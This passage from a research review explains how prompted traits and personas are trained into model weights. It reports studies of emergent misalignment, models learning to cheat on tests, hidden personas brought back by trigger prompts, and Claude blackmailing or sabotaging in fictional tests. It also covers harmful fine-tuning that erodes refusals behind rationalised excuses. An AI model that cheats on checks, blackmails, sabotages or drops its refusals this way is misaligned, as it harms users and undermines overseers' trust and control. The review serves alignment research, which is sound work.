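Plain fine-tuning on the prompted model's replies came by far the closest to matching the prompted model's scores. The fine-tuned task vector was within 6 points of the prompted model in all six cases, with an average gap of 3.5 points. The average gap was 10.3 points for contrastive weight steering, 14.8 for the training-free vector and 40.3 for run-time steering.

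Part of the reason is that Perin and colleagues tuned the other methods for the highest trait score. In Qwen, the training-free vector overshot the prompted model's sycophancy by 25 points, and a smaller α would have brought it closer. Tuning can't fix the evil version of Llama in the same way, because it fell 32 points short of the prompted model and its output was already too incoherent to sacrifice more coherence for a stronger trait.

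Vectors written into the weights also combined better than the run-time vectors that Subbiah and colleagues tested, at least for suppressing traits. Perin and colleagues subtracted the vectors for all three traits from Llama's weights and then prompted the model to show each trait. All three scores stayed below 2, and math accuracy was slightly higher than in the unchanged model. With three run-time vectors, the scores were between 17 and 56, and math accuracy fell to 55.0%. However, the edited model's coherence in the sycophancy test dropped to 61. The traits also overlap, since subtracting the hallucination vector alone cut the evil score from 95 to 26. Suppressing them together may therefore be easier than adding unrelated traits such as sarcasm and brevity, which Perin and colleagues did not test.

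### A prompt as a change to the weights

Prompts and weights are also connected in theory. In each layer, a small network called an MLP processes the output of attention separately for each token, and the prompt affects the MLP only through that output. The output is *a* without the prompt and *a* + δ with it.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the MLP responds to a exactly as it would to a + δ if its first weight matrix W changes by

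ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This is the earlier rank-one formula with Wδ in place of s and a single input a in place of the average. Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). This holds for any prompt, as long as a is not zero. In a real model, part of the attention output also bypasses the MLP, so a second change, such as one to a bias, has to add the missing δ.

Goldwaser and colleagues found a replacement for that second change that works in models without biases, and extended the proof to all layers at once. In tests with Gemma 3, the changed model without the prompt produced almost exactly the same probabilities as the prompted model.

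This doesn't yet make a prompt permanent, because a and δ differ at every token. The software has to compute new weight changes for each token, and it needs the prompt to do so. Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed change generally cannot represent a prompt exactly.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, proves that the constant vector that approximates δ with the smallest squared error is the average of δ over the example tokens. This is a good reason to compute steering vectors from averages, though persona vectors are computed by comparing prompts for and against a trait, not by measuring δ.

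The paper also derives the best fixed matrix:

M = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

This solution is unique only if the examples' attention outputs aᵢ cover every direction in the activation space, which takes at least as many tokens as the space has dimensions. Most of the tests by Mazzawi and colleagues used five or ten short examples, so they probably didn't meet this condition. If so, many matrices would have fit the examples equally well but behaved differently on new inputs. The proofs also don't guarantee that the remaining error is small.

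The method worked well for simple tasks in Gemma 3 1B. The changed model added and multiplied small numbers without being told to, with 100% accuracy. It detoxified sentences about as well as the prompted model did (6.2% of its rewrites were toxic, compared with 6.7%), but its rewrites were less similar to the reference rewrites. It did much worse at naming capitals, getting 47.6% right compared with 79.0% for the prompted model.

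The clearest weakness was sensitivity to wording. Mazzawi and colleagues wrote a made-up dictionary with 32 entries into the weights. The model retrieved 91% of the entries when the questions followed the wording of the examples, but only 42.7% when the wording differed. A disposition has to hold across far more varied inputs. None of these tasks was a disposition, and the model was very small, so the theory currently explains why prompts and weight changes are related better than it shows how to convert one into the other.

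### Steering as practice material

Reinforcement learning can build a vector's effect into the weights without converting the vector into a matrix. In *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes several replies to the same question while being steered at different strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the replies that earned the highest rewards, after which the vector is no longer needed.

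The reward is the score for a correct answer plus a multiple of the steering strength. For the sarcastic assistant, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the multiple is 1. Five correct replies generated at strengths of -0.3, -0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3 would earn 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, so training would favor the most sarcastic one. If the most sarcastic reply were factually wrong, it would earn 0.3 and training would discourage it. The method doesn't need a judge to rate the sarcasm, but it relies on the vector to produce it.

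Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B to make its explanations sound either more expert or more elementary. They derived the vector from 200 pairs of replies that a stronger model had rewritten in opposite styles, rather than from a system prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the original model scored 26.3 for expertise. Training it to sound expert raised the score to 64.3, and training it to sound elementary lowered it to 12.4. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to about 75% in both cases because the training also rewarded correct answers.

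They also tried a written instruction instead of a vector. As in the method of Lazaridis and colleagues, the model was given the instruction only while writing its practice replies. This version scored only 30.5 for expert style and 26.1 for elementary style. On a set of mathematics problems, though, it scored 39.8 and 20.1, compared with 46.1 and 19.9 for the vector, so the advantage depends on the task.

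The vector probably did better partly because the original model assigned much higher probability to the steered replies than to the prompted ones, so it could learn them with smaller changes. Steering at a range of strengths also gave it intermediate examples, which a single instruction does not provide.

VSPO is a promising way to strengthen a trait without losing accuracy, but it is not designed to copy a prompt. Stronger steering keeps increasing the reward until correctness suffers, even if the prompted assistant was only mildly sarcastic. To get a faithful copy, an engineer would have to reward replies for matching the prompted model's level of sarcasm instead.

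## How does supervised fine-tuning differ from context distillation?

The simplest way to train a prompted behavior into a model is to save the prompted model's replies and fine-tune on them without the prompt. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* does this with a prompt of about 245 words that gives rules for identifying the language of a text. Qwen3.5-4B labeled 12 sentences with the prompt, and a LoRA adapter then learned to produce the same labels without it. The prompted model got 10 of the 12 right, but labeled Turkish as English and Urdu as Arabic. The trained model got 10 of 12 new sentences right and confused the same languages.

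The tutorial calls SFT on a prompted model's replies "prompt distillation" or "context distillation", although the student isn't trained on the teacher's probabilities. The name is fair if the replies are unedited, because the goal is then the same as in context distillation. But the student learns less from each reply than it would with the probabilities, and engineers often edit the replies before training, which changes the goal.

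### The same loss, from samples

The loss in SFT is the *cross-entropy*. For each token in the training text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave that token. Let p be the prompted teacher's distribution for the next token and q the student's. If the teacher writes the training text, token x appears with probability p(x), so the average loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) − Σ p(x) log p(x) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p).

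H(p) is the teacher's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its outputs are. It doesn't depend on the student, so training can lower the average only by lowering the forward KL divergence, which is the usual loss in context distillation. The same is true of whole replies, because the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

In the microwave example, the prompted teacher chooses "Oh" over "No" 70% of the time and the untrained student does so 10% of the time. The average cross-entropy is 1.64, which is the sum of the KL divergence (1.03) and the teacher's entropy (0.61). A student that copies the teacher perfectly still has a loss of 0.61, so you can't tell how good the copy is from the SFT loss alone.

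The equation requires samples that follow the teacher's own probabilities. Engineers often change these probabilities with the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores before the softmax function. A temperature of 0.25 raises the teacher's 70% for "Oh" to 97%, and one of 1.5 lowers it to 64%. The tutorial uses a temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token. That works for language labels, but a persona trained this way would lose the teacher's variety and might be stronger than the original.

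### One label or the whole distribution

A single sample gives the student a *hard target*. If the teacher wrote "Oh", the target is 1 for "Oh" and 0 for "No". Distillation gives the student a *soft target* of 0.70 for "Oh" and 0.30 for "No". The table shows the slope of the loss for "Oh", which is again the student's probability minus the target. A negative slope means training raises the student's probability of "Oh".

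| Student's probability of "Oh" | Soft target | Hard target, sample is "Oh" | Hard target, sample is "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.70 |

In the first row, the hard targets average 0.7 · (−0.90) + 0.3 · 0.10 = −0.60, the same as the soft target. In the second row, they average zero, but each sample still pushes the student's probability up or down, even though it is already correct. These pushes cancel out over many samples, but with one reply per question and many passes through the data, the student moves toward giving 100% to whichever opening that reply had.

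Hard targets have the practical advantage of needing only text. An engineer can collect them from a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available, or from one that splits text into different tokens than the model being trained.

### A direct comparison on facts

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of target directly in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*. They took about 200 passages from each of four sources (Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews) and had a model write questions about each passage and answer them with the passage in its context. They then trained the same model, with a LoRA adapter, to answer without the passage. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on new questions, averaged over the four sources.

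| Training | Temperature of the training answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, standard version | 1.5 | 88.4 |
| Distillation, teacher's probabilities unchanged | 1.5 | 86.8 |
| Distillation, standard version | 0.25 | 87.3 |
| SFT | 0.25 | 80.7 |
| SFT | 1.5 | 78.3 |

(The standard version applies a temperature of 2 to both models' probabilities in the loss, which gives unlikely tokens more weight.)

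Distillation also outperformed SFT by about 6 to 7 points in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters. SFT needed roughly ten times as many training questions to match distillation trained on 20 questions for each test question. SFT also caused more forgetting: on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, Llama's average score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 after distillation and to 31.9 after SFT. Mixing in ordinary instructions, with a loss that kept the student close to the original model on them, limited the drop after distillation to 1.1 points.

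The comparison probably somewhat overstates how much worse hard targets are. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 trains the SFT model to imitate a sharpened version of the teacher, and sampling at 1.5 trains it to imitate a noisier one, so neither SFT run in the table used samples from the teacher's actual distribution. Distillation avoids this problem because its targets are the teacher's probabilities, and the sampled answer only supplies the context. The training also went through the same data about ten times, which favors soft targets.

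These results are for facts, and the gap may be smaller for dispositions such as sarcasm. A given fact appears in a small share of the training answers, whereas sarcasm appears in nearly all of them, so random variation from sampling is more likely to average out. Perin and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning came close to the prompted model's trait scores, though two models with the same sarcasm score can make quite different jokes.

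### What edited replies add

SFT stops being a form of context distillation when the training replies no longer come straight from the prompted model.

Filtering the replies is the mildest change. It adds nothing that the prompted model couldn't have written, but it changes how often each kind of reply occurs. If the prompted assistant is sarcastic in 80% of its replies and a judge model discards the rest, the student learns to be sarcastic all the time. This is an improvement if the other 20% were failures. But if they were sincere answers to people in emergencies, the student doesn't learn the prompted assistant's good judgment about when to drop the sarcasm.

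Rewriting the replies can add wording and reasoning that the prompted model would never have produced. Replies from a larger model also bring in that model's knowledge and style, which doesn't always help. When Kujanpää and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on answers from the 70-billion-parameter version, its accuracy was 80.3%, about the same as when it was trained on its own answers. With answers from Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy fell to 76.9%. The researchers suspect the student spent its training imitating an unfamiliar style instead of learning the facts. Only the smallest student, Qwen2.5-3B, clearly benefited from a larger model's answers, rising from 72.5% to 78.7%.

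Fine-tuning on human demonstrations differs even more from context distillation, because the prompt has no role in the training. A comedy writer can supply better jokes than the model can, and a sense of when not to joke, but the student also copies any bad habits the writer has.

Preference pairs change the loss too. In *direct preference optimization*, a common method, each question comes with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and training minimizes

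−log σ(β · [log(p_θ(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p_θ(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

where p₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls whenever the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs can therefore show the model what to avoid, such as a joke that insults the user, which the other kinds of example cannot do directly. But if the sarcastic reply always wins, nothing in this loss tells the model to stop at the prompted model's 70%.

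### Leaving the prompt in the training text

Whether the system prompt stays in the student's input matters at least as much as who writes the replies. If the prompt stays, the teacher and student start training as the same model with the same prompt, so the KL divergence between them is zero and the sampled replies provide no training signal on average. If the prompt is removed, the loss measures the gap between prompted and unprompted behavior, and training reduces that gap.

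Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, wanted to train models on their own replies with the same system prompt in place. They expected the models to learn almost nothing this way, so they discarded every reply containing a word that began with the letter "a", which gave the models something to learn.

When someone else wrote the replies, or an engineer edited them, there is a gap to learn from even with the prompt in place. But the prompt already explains part of the behavior. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much with

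log p₀(y | s, u) − log p₀(y | u),

the amount by which the prompt s raises the log probability of the reply y to the message u. If the prompt raises a sarcastic reply's probability from 10% to 70%, this comes to 1.95. The larger the number, the less the weights have to change to account for the sarcasm.

A company that fine-tunes on its chat logs with the system prompt still in them may get a model that follows the prompt a little better but is no more sarcastic without it. Replacing the prompt with another fixed text is also risky. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary prompt, if used throughout training, can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. To make a behavior the default, it is safer to train on some examples with no system prompt and others with a variety of unrelated ones.

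### Inoculation prompting

In late 2025, two groups used this effect deliberately to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait that appears alongside a wanted one in its training data. In their method, *inoculation prompting*, the engineer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. For example, a company whose only witty training replies are also rude could train with the instruction "Be rude" and hope the model keeps only the wit.

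In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from these answers. When every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned only the Spanish. The Spanish prompt also weakened the capitals habit in GPT-4.1, but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

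They also tested it on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced this in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters. In another test, they taught Qwen2.5-7B that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish. An equivalent prompt about a character who speaks in capitals had a weaker effect.

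Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can learn a skill from flawed examples. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the one test shown and failed others. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though every example showed cheating. The researchers think the model learned to follow instructions and write proper code from these examples without learning to cheat.

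They also found that a useful way to choose a prompt is to measure how strongly it brings out the unwanted behavior before training. This measure's correlation with the prompt's success as an inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the cheating test with Qwen-2-7B, the measure was useless because no prompt made the untrained model cheat. The exact wording can also matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

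Later tests have confirmed the main effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Inoculation prompting also seems to work in commercial training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic of a 75–90% reduction in misalignment caused by cheating during production reinforcement learning.

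Inoculation prompting does poorly when the model can't or won't follow the prompt. Riché and colleagues tried it on a cipher the model didn't know, on hate speech it refused to write, and on a base model that followed instructions unreliably. It was among the worst methods in all three cases. They did better with an adapter they had trained on the unwanted trait, kept frozen during the main training and then removed. But with the basic version of this adapter, the model lost more of the wanted trait, and the overall advantage was uncertain.

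Suppressing a bad behavior also doesn't teach a model a good one. A model that stops agreeing with wrong answers isn't much help unless it also corrects them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used math problems to test whether inoculated models correct a user's mistake, and found that they rarely did.

### Prompts that bring the behavior back

The unwanted trait often remains in the model, where the inoculation prompt or anything similar can trigger it. Tan and colleagues noticed that system prompts about code security could bring back the misalignment.

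Dubiński and colleagues showed that this tie can be loose. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same formatting as those 90. Inoculating with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to almost nothing in nine of ten runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the trained models were given that prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the persona, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the run, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

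This doesn't happen with every prompt. A second inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a famous person of the 20th century might have given, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts revive the behavior most strongly when their activations are close to those of the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicts their strength better than similarity between the texts does.

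Training a model on its own replies reduces misaligned answers to unrelated questions in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training replies itself, the same prompt later led it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when Qwen3-32B had written them. Training on its own replies also stopped harmless prompts, and prompts asking for the opposite behavior, from triggering any misaligned answers. The approach worked in DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not in Qwen3-32B.

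It may also explain a puzzle Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*. Fairly general inoculation prompts worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies, but Wichers and colleagues needed very specific ones for SFT. General permission to cheat probably makes the model likely to cheat in its own ways, but not to use the particular trick in somebody else's solution.

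Researchers have tried replacing the inoculation prompt with a specially trained token so that the behavior is not tied to ordinary text. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), none of 1,040 typed system prompts put Qwen into the same internal state as the trained token. The method still failed for harassment and for agreement with wrong answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) had less success with a similar token. All three new prompts it tested with that token raised misalignment, as did many prompts that negated the token or replaced it with an English synonym.

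These failures suggest why leaving the instruction in the training text is a mistake for someone who wants a permanent behavior. If "be sarcastic" stays in the text, the model may not be sarcastic by default but may become sarcastic when a user writes "please don't be sarcastic".

### How laboratories train on written principles

In 2024, OpenAI described *deliberative alignment*, in which a model writes reasoning and answers with a safety specification in its prompt. OpenAI then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model on that output, with the specification removed from the prompt.

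In *Teaching Claude Why*, the most detailed recent account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They first had the model respond to similar scenarios, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

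They then had the model write transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to reject deception, and removed those instructions before training. With the best instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The model behaved well in transcripts written with and without the extra instructions, but with them it also explained its ethical reasons, which made the transcripts better training data.

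A different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude answered with part of the constitution in its system prompt, and a second instance of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure. Copying the prompted model faithfully would therefore have worked poorly here, because nearly all the benefit came from the rewriting.

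Kutasov and colleagues also tried something like inoculation in reverse. They put a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training, which reduced misconduct further. This fits the same explanation, because the prompt makes a good response less likely, so the weights have to change more to produce it.

Anthropic also trains on documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about well-behaved AI systems. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is compatible with the finding by Askell and colleagues that fine-tuning on a prompt's text is a poor substitute for distilling the prompt, because the training was different. Anthropic's documents discuss and illustrate the principles in many ways instead of repeating one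 text, the largest sets contained over 300 million tokens, and ordinary chat training followed. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully taken on the character.

Kutasov and colleagues report using these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so training on written principles works at commercial scale. They did not set out to measure how closely the result matches a model with the constitution in its prompt.

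Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual fine-tuning on conversations. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The same might be true of a persona. A model first trained on documents about an assistant that mocks questions but never the people asking them might learn a kinder sort of sarcasm from a set of sarcastic replies than it would from the replies alone.

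## Which method holds when a user asks the model to drop the behavior?

A user may ask a sarcastic assistant to talk normally. If the sarcasm comes from a system prompt, the model has two conflicting instructions and may follow the newer one. A steering vector keeps pushing the model toward sarcasm whatever the user writes. If the model was trained to be sarcastic, the context contains no instruction for the user's request to override, and sarcasm may now be the model's normal way of talking.

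*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison of the three methods. It tests the same 11 personas in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, using system prompts, steering and two stages of training. The models easily dropped personas set by system prompts when asked, and kept trained personas best. It is less clear why the trained personas lasted, and whether a model should resist such a request from its user at all.

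### From a constitution to a character

The personas include sarcastic, poetic, over-apologetic, loving and deliberately misaligned assistants. For each one, the researchers wrote a *constitution* of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona describes an assistant that teases users gently but stays respectful.

The first stage of training is called "distillation". The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, is much larger than the student. It answers a set of questions with a system prompt that contains the constitution and an instruction not to mention its traits. The student answers the same questions without the constitution. Direct preference optimization then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Some of the questions come from a general dataset, and others target particular statements in the constitution.

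In the second stage, *introspection*, the student writes 12,000 transcripts and then trains on them with SFT. In 10,000 of them it answers questions about itself, such as what its main drives are, and some of these answers repeat the constitution's principles. In the other 2,000 it plays both sides of a ten-turn conversation. (One conversation between two copies of a sarcastic model covered the process of watching paint dry in great detail.)

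The student has the constitution in its system prompt when it writes these transcripts, but not when it trains on them. It therefore learns from its own prompted output, which makes the introspection stage closer to context distillation than the stage called distillation is. However, the student learns from sampled text rather than from the teacher's probabilities.

### Telling the model to stop role-playing

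To test how firmly each method held, Maiya and colleagues had the models answer 500 questions from a dataset they had not used to train the models. They trained a classifier on these replies to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each one. They also had the models answer each question eight more times, each time with a different instruction added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." The classifier then predicted which persona had produced each of the new replies.

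The score is *F1*, which combines precision and recall. Suppose the classifier labels 100 replies as sarcastic and is right about 80 of them, but the sarcastic model wrote 160 replies. Its precision is 80/100 = 0.8 and its recall is 80/160 = 0.5, so F1 is 2 · 0.8 · 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among 11 personas scores about 0.09.

Prompted models did worst when users asked them to drop the behavior, often falling back into the tone of an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the behavior much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models had the highest average scores, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

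However, the eight instructions differ in what they require. About half tell the model to be itself, for example by responding "in a way that feels most like you". A model that is sarcastic by default can follow such an instruction and still be sarcastic. The others clearly require a different style, such as that of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, so a model that stays sarcastic does not follow them. Maiya and colleagues averaged the scores over all eight, so the result mixes a change in the model's default behavior with a failure to change style on request.

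The classifier also has to choose one of the 11 personas, because it has no category for an ordinary assistant. A high score shows that the persona is still recognizable in the replies, but it could be much milder than before.

### Continuing after an ordinary answer

Earlier turns in a conversation can also make a model drop its persona, even if the user never asks it to. In another test, the original model gave an ordinary answer to a question, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognized the persona in that reply.

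| F1 of the second reply | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The introspection stage clearly helped in all three models. Maiya and colleagues did not run this test with system prompts or steering, so we can't tell from it whether training works better than either method. The test is also mild, because the conversation includes only one ordinary reply.

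### Coherence, preferences and ability

A persona that persists through every request to drop it is not much use if the model writes nonsense. When asked whether vaccines are mainly a way for doctors to make money, the steered Llama produced long strings of hyphenated words in capital letters. The trained version answered in normal sentences, mocking the user's research on YouTube.

GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two replies was more coherent, given the persona. Maiya and colleagues kept only the judgments that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the full method won.

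| Full method compared with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Training and prompting are practically tied on Gemma, since the standard error is 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma exaggerates less than the other two models when prompted to play a persona. If so, training may have little advantage in coherence over prompting for any model that handles its prompt well.

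GLM was both the teacher and the judge, and it may have been biased toward replies that resembled its own. This could have inflated the win rates over prompting and steering. It is less likely to explain the wins over distillation alone, because both models in that comparison had learned from GLM's answers.

Maiya and colleagues also tested which traits a model chooses. They gave it two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge identified the trait from the reply. From 25,000 such replies, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, using the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses.

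Training made the models' preferences stronger and more alike. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The models' preference for opposing traits such as arrogance also weakened, although the constitutions describe only the desired traits. Maiya and colleagues see this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. However, the models may have become more alike simply because all three had imitated the same teacher.

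Three of the personas were tested on five standard benchmarks. The table shows results first for MMLU, then for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Accuracy (%), MMLU / TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4 / 45.9 | 74.1 / 54.7 | 60.6 / 43.9 |
| Flourishing (puts humanity's interests first) | 64.1 / 42.9 | 74.2 / 47.9 | 59.5 / 44.5 |
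| Loving | 65.3 / 45.4 | 74.4 / 47.4 | 59.2 / 46.6 |
| Misaligned | 53.9 / 34.1 | 73.5 / 35.6 | 56.8 / 35.8 |

The two well-meaning personas lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about 7 points, with standard errors of little more than 1 point. Maiya and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that only the misaligned persona lowered performance notably, perhaps because its constitution calls for misleading answers. However, Qwen gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

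### Which conclusions survive

The finding that users can easily talk a small model out of a prompted persona is fairly reliable. It is consistent with prompted personas fading in long conversations, and the test did not depend on careful tuning of the prompt.

The ranking of training above steering is less certain. Maiya and colleagues set the steering strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, until the replies looked similar. A better setting might have made steering work in Qwen. They also computed each vector from replies to a single request, "please talk about anything", which may have limited the vectors' quality. Still, having to find a new strength for every model is a disadvantage of steering.

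The introspection stage made the personas hold better, but it is unclear whether introspection itself was responsible. The stage added about 8 million tokens of training to the roughly 6 million in the first stage, and another 8 million tokens of ordinary conversation in character might have worked as well.

The experiment gives little evidence about context distillation in the strict sense. The students imitated a prompted GLM, a larger model, so they may have learned its better performance of the persona. Preference training can also push the student past the teacher. In the microwave example, the untrained student starts with "Oh" 10% of the time, and its loss is 0.69 at the researchers' setting of β = 0.1. The loss falls to 0.55 when the student reaches the prompted teacher's rate of 70%, and to 0.41 if it reaches 99%. Maiya and colleagues added a KL divergence penalty for stability,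 which limits such changes but does not make 70% the target.

The rejected answers in this training were the student's ordinary replies, which are close to what a user wants when asking the model to drop the persona. So the first stage directly trained the student away from the kind of reply that the test later required. Context distillation could instead teach the student to drop the persona on request, if the training questions included requests to be serious and the prompted teacher complied. A student that resists such requests more than the prompted model does is a less faithful copy of that model.

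### Larger models and longer conversations

Later work has extended the method to larger models, though mostly with other tests. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) used a modified version to raise or lower five personality traits in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher made almost no difference. For most of the larger models, however, they ran only multiple-choice tests of personality and knowledge.

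They also tried to make Llama-3.1-8B less open to new experience over conversations of 15 turns. With a system prompt, openness fell at first but drifted back to its normal level. It stayed low with a trained adapter and with *activation capping*, a relative of steering that limits how far the activations can move along a direction. The test covered only 20 conversations per method, and the researchers did not match the methods' initial strength. Still, the result suggests that a well-designed intervention on activations can be as steady as training.

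*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied the full method to Llama 3.3 70B, with DeepSeek V4 as the teacher and historical personas such as Charles Darwin in 1882. The researchers inserted a false belief from the period as the model's own statement, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the ether. The user then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

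The fully trained models defended the false belief 62% of the time, compared with 14% after plain SFT on 300 examples. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 42% and 17%. More examples alone don't seem to close the gap. In a separate control with one persona, the 70-billion-parameter model defended such beliefs only 3% of the time after SFT on about 7,000 examples. The persona's system prompt stayed in place during the main comparison, so the result doesn't show how well the character holds without it. The models trained with plain SFT often gave up the belief but kept speaking as the character.

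The company that deploys a model can also push against its trained character by adding a contrary system prompt. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) tested this with loving, sarcastic and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Each version answered moral dilemmas under system prompts for each of the three characters, and models scored the answers by comparing them. Training accounted for 78.5% of the differences in the scores and the prompt for 21.5%, leaving aside any effects of particular combinations of training and prompt.

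The relative influence of training and the prompt depended on the trait. How loving the answers were depended almost entirely on training (95.2%), while how misaligned they were depended more on the prompt (57.4%). A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behavior, probably because the original model had already learned to be helpful and harmless, so a kind prompt works with that earlier training and a malicious one works against it. With the same method, how well a character resists prompts may therefore depend on how well it suits the original model.

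A model that keeps a behavior when a user asks it to stop may still lose that behavior under further training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution that included avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reward training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Reminding the constitution-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

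Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning also included an excuse for why the rules didn't apply, for instance that a shiv is only a small weapon. The original model's reasoning included one before 34% of its harmful answers.

*Context Awareness* found better protection against a different kind of harmful fine-tuning. All 11 personas from Open Character Training made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to become seriously misaligned. Most also protected Llama-3.1-8B, but the sarcastic persona made it far more vulnerable.

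### When the model works as an agent

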